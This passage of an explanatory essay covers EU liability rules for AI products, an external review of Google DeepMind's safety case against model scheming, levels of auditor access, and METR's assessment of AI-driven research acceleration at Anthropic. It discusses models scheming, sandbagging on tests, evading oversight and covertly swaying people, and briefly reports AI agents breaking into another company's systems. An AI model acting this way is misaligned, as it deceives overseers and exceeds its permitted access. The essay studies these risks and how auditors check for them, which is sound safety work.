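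If the manufacturer ignores the order, the court presumes that the mower was defective. To escape liability, the manufacturer must then prove that the mower was safe, which is harder because it has withheld its own tests. Anna must still prove her injury and its cause, though the court could presume the causal link because a cut hand is typical of a mower that fails to recognise people. But the refusal does not show what was wrong with the mower, so the judge would have to accept the defect that Anna alleges before deciding whether her injury was typical of it.

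If the manufacturer complies, the log may show that the software misclassified Anna as a shrub, which she can use to prove the defect directly. If the documents are complete but nobody can work out why the mower kept going, Anna would argue that proof is excessively difficult and use the video and the complaints to show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer could answer with trials in which the mower reliably stopped for kneeling people.

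She might not need the documents. The recitals give an exploding glass bottle as an example of an obvious malfunction. A mower that runs into someone standing on an open lawn probably qualifies too, but a court might hesitate if the person was half hidden by flowers.

The manufacturer's best defense may be that it has nothing to disclose. If the law required the mower to keep a log and it could not, the court presumes a defect for that reason. If no law required a log, the missing log creates no presumption. The same applies to tests that nobody ran, so the directive only partly prevents a company from defending itself as Workday did, by saying it had no data on bias. Not testing still carries some risk, because a manufacturer that never tests its mowers is more likely to sell a defective one, and is liable even if it did not know of the defect.

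Refusing to disclose evidence may also save the manufacturer money. Suppose that 100 owners have suffered injuries like Anna's and that the test reports would be enough to prove all their claims. Refusing to disclose the reports costs the manufacturer €50,000 in Anna's case, but disclosing them could cost €5 million if the other owners found out. The manufacturer might prefer to accept the presumption, or to settle with Anna before the judge makes an order. Each of the other owners could ask for the same reports, so the tactic works only while few of them sue. National law may also punish a party that disobeys a disclosure order. Member states must publish their higher courts' final judgments in these cases, but this doesn't cover cases that settle before judgment.

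### The AI Liability Directive

Anna has a claim because the mower injured her. If a recruitment program had unfairly rejected her job application, she would have no claim under the directive, which does not treat discrimination by itself as damage. According to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive*, a second law would have made a case like this easier to bring. The European Commission proposed that law, the *AI Liability Directive*, in September 2022.

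The proposal covered claims based on fault, which national law governs. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, it would have applied to users of AI systems as well as their providers, so Anna could have relied on it against the employer. It would have added several things:

- Courts could have ordered disclosure about a high-risk AI system before a claim began, if the company had refused a request for the evidence. They could also have ordered companies to preserve evidence.
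- If a defendant disobeyed in the course of a claim, the court would have presumed that it had breached the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.
- Once fault was established or presumed, the court could have presumed that it had caused the AI system's output, as long as this was reasonably likely. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output caused the damage.

The proposal's early disclosure would have helped people decide whether to sue, whereas the revised Product Liability Directive leaves disclosure before a lawsuit to national law. But Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), a legal analysis, points out that the proposal did not define fault. The proposal also excluded damage "caused by a human assessment" where the AI had only advised. An employer could have argued that a recruiter, not the program, had rejected Anna, though according to the analysis,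 courts could have read the exclusion narrowly.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed AI Liability Directive, and published the withdrawal that October (Council of the European Union, *Withdrawal of Commission proposals*, 2025). Its stated reason was "no foreseeable agreement". IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* adds that the technology industry had been pushing for simpler rules. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that the commissioner Jozef Síkela said in a parliamentary debate in October 2026 that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments had been very reluctant.

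Supporters of the withdrawal also thought the law unnecessary. In its commentary *The EU legislative machine pulls back from ePrivacy Reg*, the law firm Reed Smith considered ordinary civil liability sufficient now that the product rules cover software. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari said in the 2026 debate that the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, was already a full rulebook.

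Socialist and Green members wanted the proposal back. Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act, argued that fines under the act punish companies without compensating victims, who still struggle to prove fault and causation. This is a strong reply to Kokalari, because a fine does not compensate an applicant who lost a job. Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn* reports that Axel Voss, a German centre-right member, saw enough "loopholes" in 2024 to continue with the proposal, although he worried about overlap with the product rules.

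The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, argued that the proposal would have led to fragmented rules across member states (IPWatchdog, *EU Commission Confirms that SEP Regulation, AI Liability Directive are Officially Scrapped*, 2025). The proposal did let each state adopt rules more favourable to claimants, but withdrawing it did not prevent fragmentation. In September 2026 Italy introduced its own disclosure orders for AI systems (Mondaq, *Italy’s Evolving AI Framework*). If a party withholds documents that the AI Act requires, such as logs, an Italian court may treat the claimant's allegations as admitted. The court also presumes that a breach of the act caused the damage, unless the defendant proves otherwise.

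### Harm that the directive does not cover

Only natural persons can claim under the revised Product Liability Directive, though others can sue on their behalf. The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used even partly for work, and purely financial loss. It would therefore not have helped a sub-postmaster whose only loss was the money paid to cover a false shortfall shown by Horizon.

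Harm caused while AI systems are being tested may also fall outside the directive. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive because it is a company, and a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member, wants a new liability law to cover testing and development, Stanciuc reports. Virkkunen maintains that the AI Act is enough to deal with autonomous agents (Jahangir, 2026, *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*).

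A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence could matter a great deal for AI systems that behave in unexpected ways, although under the recitals a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. Courts will have to decide how the defence applies to such products.

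These measures apply only after somebody has been hurt. The prospect of a disclosure order may encourage manufacturers to test more carefully beforehand, but it may also encourage their engineers to put fewer doubts in writing.

### Transposition by the member states

The EU's new Product Liability Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted three states that had finished: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. Twelve had prepared drafts, seven had taken only initial steps, and five had made no known public progress. Germany, one of the twelve, published its act on 27 October. Spain was still at an early stage around then, according to The Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive*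 (2026).

A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026) explains that the German act goes further than Article 9. Courts can also order disclosure from third parties, such as a software supplier or a market surveillance authority. The court can penalise a supplier that refuses, but the refusal does not create a presumption against the manufacturer. An independent expert can examine source code or training data while the opposing party sees the evidence only through its lawyers. These terms are much better than those Cybergenetics offered Corey Pickett's expert. The German parliament also rejected proposals for stricter rules on how specific a disclosure request must be.

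Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that would let courts help claimants who face less than the "excessive difficulties" of proof the directive requires, although the directive generally forbids national rules that are stricter or more lenient than its own. Reed Smith expects that judges may have to decide whether the wording is allowed. Finland will also continue to deny manufacturers the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect.

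The 1985 directive continues to apply to older products, so both sets of rules will be in force for about ten years. But a software update that substantially changes an older product can bring it under the new rules, because the law then treats the product as newly placed on the market. AI systems may come under the new rules sooner than other products because companies update them often.

### The same presumption before approval

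A safety regulator could apply the rule before a product goes on sale, presuming that the product is unsafe and refusing approval if the developer withholds evidence the regulator has asked for. No one would have to suffer an injury or prove what caused it, and the regulator would not have to show that a claim is plausible before asking for documents.

A developer would lose far more by withholding evidence before approval than after an accident. In Anna's case, the mower's manufacturer could withhold its tests and lose €50,000, but if it withheld them before approval, it would lose all its sales. Trade secrets would also be a weaker excuse for withholding evidence from an inspector bound to confidentiality. If a test was missing, the developer could still run it before approval, which may be impossible after an accident.

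A regulator that already makes developers prove safety would gain little from a presumption of defect. Britain's nuclear inspectors could withhold their approval of the UK EPR without one. The presumption would matter more where officials tend to approve any application with the right paperwork, or where a minister is pressing for a quick decision. An official required by law to refuse would need less courage to do so. The pressure might then shift to whether the developer had rebutted the presumption.

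The presumption also works only if someone asks for the evidence, and Japan's nuclear regulator did not know that TEPCO had a tsunami calculation to ask for. A regulator could avoid this problem by asking for every result that contradicts the safety case and requiring a senior manager to sign that the answer is complete. If a missing result was found later, the regulator could presume the product unsafe and suspend its approval until the developer proved otherwise. The regulator would still need staff to read what the developer sends, which QinetiQ did not do for the Nimrod.

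## Reviewing Google DeepMind's safety case from published documents

The six people who examined a safety case by Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, worked almost entirely from what the company had chosen to publish. Unlike a regulator that can refuse approval, they could not insist on seeing a missing test.

Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the case in May 2025. It dealt with the danger that a language model might scheme, or covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. The researchers argued that their model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm even if it had such aims. They did not try to show that it had none, which would have been much harder.

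Barrett and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, judged this safety case by the standard they thought right for deciding whether to deploy a model. Google DeepMind may not have written it for that purpose. The company cited the case in its published description of Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory in its safety framework, and the reviewers could not tell whether anyone had relied on the case in deciding to deploy. They also thought the case was unusually open about its structure and weak points compared with what most AI companies publish.

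### An argument from inability

The case concerns two abilities. Stealth is the ability to act without overseers noticing. Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of what it is and where it is running, together with the ability to use that knowledge and look for more. As the reviewers set it out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness.
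2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
3. It therefore could not cause severe harm, even if it was misaligned.

Google DeepMind defended the first premise by citing earlier research and comparing the model to an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight had stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as those people to do the same. For the second premise, it gave the model five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness, using tasks meant to stand in for real scheming.

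The first premise matters more than it seems to. Suppose the stealth tests and the awareness tests each have a 20% chance of having missed a real ability, and the errors are independent. If severe harm requires both abilities, the conclusion has only a 4% chance of being wrong (0.2 × 0.2). If either ability alone is enough, the chance is 36% (1 − 0.8 × 0.8). But the errors may not be independent. A model that deliberately did badly on tests would make both sets of results unreliable, much as a shared fault could have disabled both computer platforms in the UK EPR.

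### Six reviewers and a strict method

Each reviewer spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or roughly four person-months in all. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for building and examining safety cases that Robin Bloomfield, a co-author of the review, devised with John Rushby. Under this method, a case is finished only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. Reviewers trace each claim through the argument to the evidence and look for defeaters, which are reasons that, if true, would undermine a claim or a step. They can also build counter-cases, which are structured arguments that the conclusion does not follow. Few arguments about a technology this new could meet the method's standard for a finished case, so the specific doubts the reviewers found matter more than the fact that they found some.

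The six first read the case separately and wrote down their doubts before comparing notes. Barrett and colleagues report that many of the problems they later worked out in detail were already visible then, and that members with more experience of AI and safety assurance saw more of them. Competence alone therefore let them spot many of the problems. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe to deploy, to counter the authors' natural bias in favour of their own case. None of the three organisations that worked on the Nimrod's safety case had taken on this role.

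The reviewers had very limited contact with Google DeepMind. The company clarified what it meant by its main claim before the project began, and could comment on a draft near the end. The clarification mattered because the claim in the diagram of the argument is that the model could not cause severe harm at all, while most of the text discusses only harm through scheming. The reviewers understood that the broader wording was deliberate, because Google DeepMind assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. The quality of that oversight is therefore central to the case.

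### Filling the gaps with assumptions

With almost no opening stage, the reviewers had to supply many of the terms themselves.

Google DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm. In another paper from 2025, the company's researchers described severe harms as "incidents consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers argued that, in the meantime, the company had to say what scale of harm its case covered. Drawing on a New York law and British security guidance, they set the threshold at more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

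It was also unclear whether the "AI model" in the claim meant the language model alone or the model together with the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The reviewers drew up a system model with eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results. According to the reviewers, Google DeepMind's tests covered only one component, the language model itself.

The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean use within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Android and Gmail. The reviewers considered both readings.

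Google DeepMind described three threats in prose: sabotage of code, of research and of decisions. It did not publish a hazard log with causes, consequences and severity ratings, or a criticality analysis. A criticality analysis determines how much rigour a safety case needs, based on how bad a failure could be, how many people or systems it could affect and how well anyone could control it. The reviewers produced both documents themselves and concluded that the case had high criticality.

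This conclusion is only partly secure. The harm is severe by definition, because the case is about severe harm, and control is uncertain because scheming is covert. But the number of people and systems exposed depends on who uses the model and for what, which the reviewers did not know. They argue that exposure would be substantial even if only Google DeepMind used the model, since the company develops advanced AI for the rest of the world. That is plausible, but if the company replied that only a few closely supervised teams used the model for minor tasks, the reviewers would have to reassess exposure.

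The assumptions also made the review take longer. Barrett and colleagues say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing analyses before continuing.

### Objections that needed only the text

The comparison with employees depends on the claim that humans under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counter-examples and highlighted two, neither of which required stealth. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and caused an estimated $2 billion or more in losses in Britain alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

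Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but CrowdStrike's failure qualifies, and one real counter-example is enough to refute "cannot". Google DeepMind could fall back on the weaker claim in its abstract that the model is "almost certainly incapable" of such harm. One disaster among a vast number of software updates is weak evidence against that claim. CrowdStrike's failure was also an accident at another company, so it reveals little about how well Google's controls would stop deliberate sabotage. Still, it shows that the premise needs evidence. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the premise, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph comparing the model to employees.

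Anyone with access to the published literature could make the next objection. Google DeepMind cited two works as evidence of an expert consensus that severe harm requires situational awareness. The reviewers read both and found that one also discusses failures that don't require it, such as a model learning the wrong goal in training. Neither work sets the minimum level of situational awareness that the safety case needs.

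The reviewers based a third objection on the published descriptions of the tests alone. Nine of the eleven awareness tests had the same basic pattern, in which the model had to realise that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers counted the eleven as about three distinct tests. Suppose that a model with real situational awareness had an even chance of failing each distinct test. It would fail all eleven about once in 2,000 attempts if they were independent, but it would fail all three once in eight. The reviewers also judged that only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to the claim, and that two others counted slightly against it. In one of those two others, which tested influence on decisions, models swayed people between 35% and 56% of the time without being detected.

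For each result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They concluded that the tests moderately supported the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro was not highly stealthy on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in use. They declined to put numbers on this because the likelihoods would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped. This seems wise, since a precise figure would have hidden the real disagreement, which is about whether the tasks resemble deployment.

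The reviewers also argue that tests of a model's behaviour can never be enough for a system that could cause severe harm. Safety engineers typically want the chance of such a failure to be around one in a billion. Establishing that with 95% confidence would take about three billion trials without a failure, all resembling real use. No AI company could meet this demand by testing alone, so they want other kinds of evidence too, such as proof of sound engineering processes and good management.

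Google DeepMind had already named ten of the reviewers' 20 defeaters in its own paper. Unlike Boeing with its simulator result, Google DeepMind published its argument, its doubts and its tests. The reviewers rightly object that it neither estimated the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable. But they also worry that public criticism might discourage developers from publishing safety cases. A developer that publishes nothing avoids such criticism, unless somebody treats its silence as a bad sign.

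### Questions that the documents could not answer

The hardest of these was why the model did badly on the tests. It may have lacked the ability, it may have lacked persistence or skill with software tools, or it may have been sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. Google DeepMind acknowledged that sandbagging was possible but, according to the reviewers, did nothing to rule it out. They list the absence of "a proof for lack of sandbagging" among the faults of the case. A proof is too much to ask for, because no set of tests could provide one, but they could fairly have asked for evidence from attempts to bring out hidden abilities.

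The reviewers could argue that human oversight often fails because people grow tired, trust machines too much or run short of time. But they could not find out how oversight worked at Google DeepMind, including who checked the model's work, how quickly anyone could intervene and what the monitors had missed.

The reviewers also could not tell whether the hazard and criticality analyses existed. They wrote that if Google DeepMind had such documents, it had not published them with the paper. An adverse inference would be weak here, because outsiders did not know whether there was anything to disclose and would not expect to find a hazard log in a research paper.

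Reviewers also had little time, because the case was meant to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. A three-month review started on the day of publication would have used up most of that period, and this review appeared eleven months after publication. Meanwhile, the company had good reason to improve its models' planning and awareness of their surroundings, since such improvements make a model more useful, but they also weaken the safety case.

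### Levels of access

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, distinguish four kinds of access that an outside evaluator can have to an AI system:

- With black-box access, she can send the system inputs and examine its outputs.
- Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the system works, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible words, some of its internal activity or its chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that it writes before an answer.
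- White-box access adds all of the internal activity, the architecture and the weights, which are the numbers that the model learned in training.
- "Outside-the-box" access covers what surrounds the model, including training data, source code, documents, logs and the company's own records. It also covers versions of the model without the usual safeguards, and permission to train the model further.

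An evaluator may also interview staff. White-box access includes grey-box access, which includes black-box access. The fourth kind is separate, so an evaluator could have the weights and still not know who uses the model.

The gaps in Google DeepMind's case call for different kinds of access:

| What the reviewers lacked | What would supply it | Kind of access |
|---|---|---|
| A definition of severe harm | A decision by the company | None |
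| A model of the system | Diagrams and descriptions of the software around the model | Documents |
| The scope of internal deployment | Lists of users, tasks and permissions | Documents and staff |
| Details of oversight | Monitoring logs, records of near misses and interviews with the people who check the work | Logs and staff |
| Hazard and criticality analyses | The company's internal risk assessments, if it has any | Documents |
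| The purpose of the case | Records of the decision to deploy | Documents and staff |
| The reason for the low scores | The model's internal activity, or further training to bring out hidden abilities | Grey-box or white-box, and permission to train |
| The behaviour of the whole system | A test copy with its usual tools and memory | Black-box access to the full system |

Most of these gaps concern documents and people, so deeper access to the model would not have filled them. Barrett and colleagues say that reviewers may not need access to the model if they get detailed descriptions, representative logs and evidence that the controls were in use. Documents and staff are easier to reach from inside a company, and the evaluation organisation METR has examined Anthropic's systems from inside Anthropic.

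Google DeepMind had released its tests, so the reviewers could also have rerun them from outside, but they do not list this among their steps. Rerunning the tests on the public version of the model might have shown how much the results depended on small changes in wording or settings, but it could not have shown how the internal version behaved.

### What evaluators received in practice

Brundage and colleagues report that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators had only the black-box access available to any customer. A few received a model before its release, but seldom more than a few weeks before. The deepest arrangements that Brundage and colleagues knew of were with government institutes in Britain and the United States and with the non-profits METR and Apollo Research. These had included access to chains of thought, some internal documents, versions of a model without safeguards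 and one staff interview. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data or the model's internal activity.

Even black-box access was unreliable. Companies limited how many questions an evaluator could ask. Some also updated a model in the middle of a test, or switched to a weaker version without notice when their computers were overloaded, so evaluators could not always be sure which model they had tested.

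Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits. At the lowest level, an auditor spends a few weeks or a little longer with black-box access, some grey-box information and a few internal documents, and takes much of what the company says on trust. They estimate the cost at $300,000 to $600,000. A second-level audit lasts for months, costs $1 million or more and includes unredacted safety cases and interviews across the company. This is the lowest level at which an auditor would verify most of a safety case and have a good chance of noticing that the developer had picked its best results. The review of Google DeepMind's case falls below the lowest level because the reviewers saw no internal documents. It still produced a long list of good objections, and took about four months of one person's work.

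The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very rough. Some of its authors work for organisations that would carry out such audits, so they have an interest in demand for them. One author, Henry Papadatos, also worked on the review of Google DeepMind's case, so the two papers' agreement about the need for access is not entirely independent.

### Trading access for data and computing power

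A company that refuses to open up its model might offer an evaluator more questions or more computing power instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how well these substitute for access. They trained small neural networks, called probes, to carry out an audit task, and varied how much of the target model the probe could see, how many examples it had and how large it was. They recorded the best performance for each combination. If two combinations perform equally well, comparing them shows how much of one resource an auditor needs to make up for having less of another.

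In one experiment, the task was to detect lies. The researchers took four openly available language models and used transcripts in which each model judged whether a statement was true, sometimes under instructions to deceive. The probe saw the question and the reply but not the instructions. Its score is the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen lie as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest reply, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average results were:

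| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A hidden layer is one of the stages of calculation between a model's input and its output. Access to one layer with 100 transcripts gave better results than no layers with 3,000, so more data made up for most of the missing access but not all of it. Each further layer added 0.01 or less. Computing power was a poor substitute for access, since a probe 25 times larger gained at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts. A developer could therefore give an auditor most of the benefit of access by revealing only the layer closest to the output, a compromise similar to the restricted access that courts can order for secret software. For one of the four models, however, more transcripts could make up for the missing layers.

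Data worked much better in a fairness audit, where the probe estimated the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. Deeper access reduced the error by only 0.01 to 0.03, while more questions reduced it by up to 0.10 if the probe was reasonably large. This makes sense because anyone who can ask enough questions can estimate the averages from the model's outputs.

In a third audit, the probe had to detect a developer who passed off the model's response to one input as its response to another. When the probe could see only the model's yes-or-no predictions, it did no better than guessing, however much data and computing power it had. A challenger can learn less from outputs alone the more she suspects that the developer or the model is misleading her.

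Determining whether Gemini 2.5 Pro was sandbagging is closer to lie detection than to the fairness audit, so extra test runs would probably be a poor substitute for access to the model's internal activity. No amount of questioning the model would reveal how many teams at Google use it or who checks its work. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and logs, but they have not yet measured how useful those are.

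Access to a model's internals also has limits. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on average for the kind of lie they were trained on, but only 0.67 for other kinds. For one of these, in which a model under pressure departed from its usual answer, the probes did little better than guessing, and more access made them slightly worse. These scores cover only these probes, and other methods may do better. But the researchers knew which replies were lies, whereas an auditor looking for sandbagging would have few confirmed examples to train a probe on.

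## METR's assessment inside Anthropic

Google DeepMind's reviewers did not know whether the company had internal documents that would answer their objections. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) had much more access at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team studied Anthropic's unpublished data and questioned its staff to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, gives the team's conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

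AI that speeds up AI research can help build a more capable successor, which may speed up research further. METR warns that extreme and dangerous capabilities could then emerge suddenly. Anthropic had argued in an August Risk Report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was low. That part of the report is in effect a safety case, and METR published a separate review of it on the same day as its assessment.

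### Eleven weeks of data and interviews

Anthropic gave METR figures on the main stages of training, the computing power used for each, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. METR also saw Anthropic's own analyses of the acceleration and its forecasts for future models. These are mostly the "outside-the-box" materials that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's case lacked. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR interviewed about 15 employees but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models. METR therefore worked largely from numbers Anthropic supplied.

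METR is funded by donations, and its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, although Anthropic and other companies give it access and free use of their models. METR would therefore lose no fee by writing a harsh report, but it might not be invited to do the next assessment.

METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. Research usually brings diminishing returns, and AI progress has depended heavily on growth in computing power, so they thought a marked speed-up would need a remarkable increase in something else. Most of the staff on the project changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence, as doubters in a critical discussion should be willing to do. This makes their conclusion more credible than if they had held it from the start.

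### About twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some disagreement remained within the team, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports.

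The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that Anthropic had already published a speed-up of 1.7 in its technical description of the Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. With the variations that Lorica reports, the estimates are:

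| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's description of Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR's calculation with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| With other companies' models included | 1.4 |
| Different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 |

The step from 1.7 to 1.9 looks small, but the unreleased models also affect whether the acceleration looks like a single jump or a lasting increase in speed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but that the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, which METR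 calls Models 2, 3 and 4 and which finished training between July and October 2026. A lasting increase would be much more worrying than a single jump, and outsiders lacked the data to tell which had happened.

All these ratios depend on the earlier rate, and METR concedes that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the index used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9, but if 12 points would have been normal, it falls to about 1.6. The index also favours tasks whose results are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on messier work. METR also names possible errors in the other direction, since some growth rates had risen again recently and the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world effects.

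METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. It tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other causes probably contributed a lot in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI mostly helped human researchers and rarely made contributions entirely on its own.

Staff estimates were far higher. In informal Slack polls, employees who used the most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and individual speedups don't translate directly into company-wide ones. If AI did 55% of a project's work 12 times faster and left the rest unchanged, the project would finish only about twice as fast.

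METR had been equally strict about a survey in Anthropic's previous Risk Report, from February. In May, METR (2026) objected to the sample size, the framing and the lack of detail in the questions, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR would have been inconsistent if it had accepted a Slack poll six months later because the answer was more dramatic.

### What Anthropic removed

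Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, and whether its findings depended significantly on the redacted material. METR could also publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative for those conclusions.

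METR provides a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. The table and remarks elsewhere in the text cover every redaction that mattered to METR's conclusions, though METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. The table partly serves as a register of tests. A legislator or a second evaluator can use it to decide what to ask for, although readers can't learn from it what the evidence showed.

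According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages or limits that could stop progress from speeding up further. METR reports that it saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks in algorithms, computing power or data for the next 12 months. This may be the most important finding in the assessment, since without bottlenecks a twofold speed-up could soon become threefold. But METR says it is not confident in its current view, which changed several times as it received more detailed information. Readers who see only the conclusion, without those details, have little basis for judging whether it is right.

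METR writes that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. It therefore concedes that the assessment does not make the evidence transparent, and that the public must rely on METR's judgement much more than is ideal for questions this important.

The redactions give less reason for suspicion than withheld results usually do, because METR saw the evidence before Anthropic removed it and could still publish its overall conclusion. But they can change how convincing that conclusion looks. METR will seem to have gone beyond its data if Anthropic removed the best evidence of acceleration, and its conclusion will look firmer than it is if Anthropic removed the best evidence against acceleration.

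In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The report had five redactions, each with a stated reason, and METR read the redacted passages. It judged that publishing any of them would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. METR's warning in November carries more weight because METR does not object to every redaction.

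### The August Risk Report and its private version

Anthropic published its Risk Report on 14 August 2026. The report is 186 pages long and covers February to July, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The blogger noted that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with less confidence than before. Anthropic's best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between its models.

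Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic publicly said AI assistance had made its internal research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. The twofold figure matters because it appears in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for managing dangerous capabilities. A post on the forum LessWrong, *AI hallucinating misleading information*, notes that Anthropic showed its models' capabilities growing faster than linearly. This still did not meet the policy's definition, "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress".

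METR received a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also judged that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

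Someone can call the risk low and still think the warning was due, because an early warning should come before the risk is high. The two sides therefore agreed on the safety case's conclusion but disagreed about one of the facts that supported it. A reviewer who looked only at the conclusion would have missed that disagreement.

A company's public account can understate the acceleration by leaving out the strongest evidence, which outsiders then can't examine. The account may also include that evidence but interpret it more cautiously than a reviewer would, which is an ordinary disagreement that the two sides can debate. Telling which has happened requires the public and non-public versions and the data behind them.

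In August, a reader of the public text could have asked how Anthropic measured the speed-up, how close it was to two, or whether unreleased models changed the answer. But she did not know that the text gave a weaker impression than the unpublished evidence supported, so she could not have asked why. METR could ask because it had both the text and the evidence. There was a similar gap with the February report, which METR worked on with an unpublished supplement that included some results of Anthropic's monitoring for acceleration.

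An attentive reader could also have asked, without seeing any private document, what "twice as fast" is compared with. Anthropic's public statement compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR's main estimate compares progress in October 2026 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Suppose that progress has doubled on METR's measure and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, progress would be 1.2 times the old rate, so AI makes it 2/1.2, or about 1.7 times, as fast as it would otherwise be. Anthropic could then truthfully deny that AI had doubled the speed of its research, even though the speed had doubled. If progress had tripled and AI still accounted for 80% of the increase, AI would make progress about 2.1 times as fast as it would otherwise be, and the denial would be false.

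The policy's phrase refers to earlier rates of progress, so it seems closer to METR's comparison. That would make the threshold easier to cross than Anthropic's statement about its research suggests. METR's verdict on the threshold was specifically about the July models, and the October estimate does not by itself show what was true in July, when the speed-up may have been smaller.

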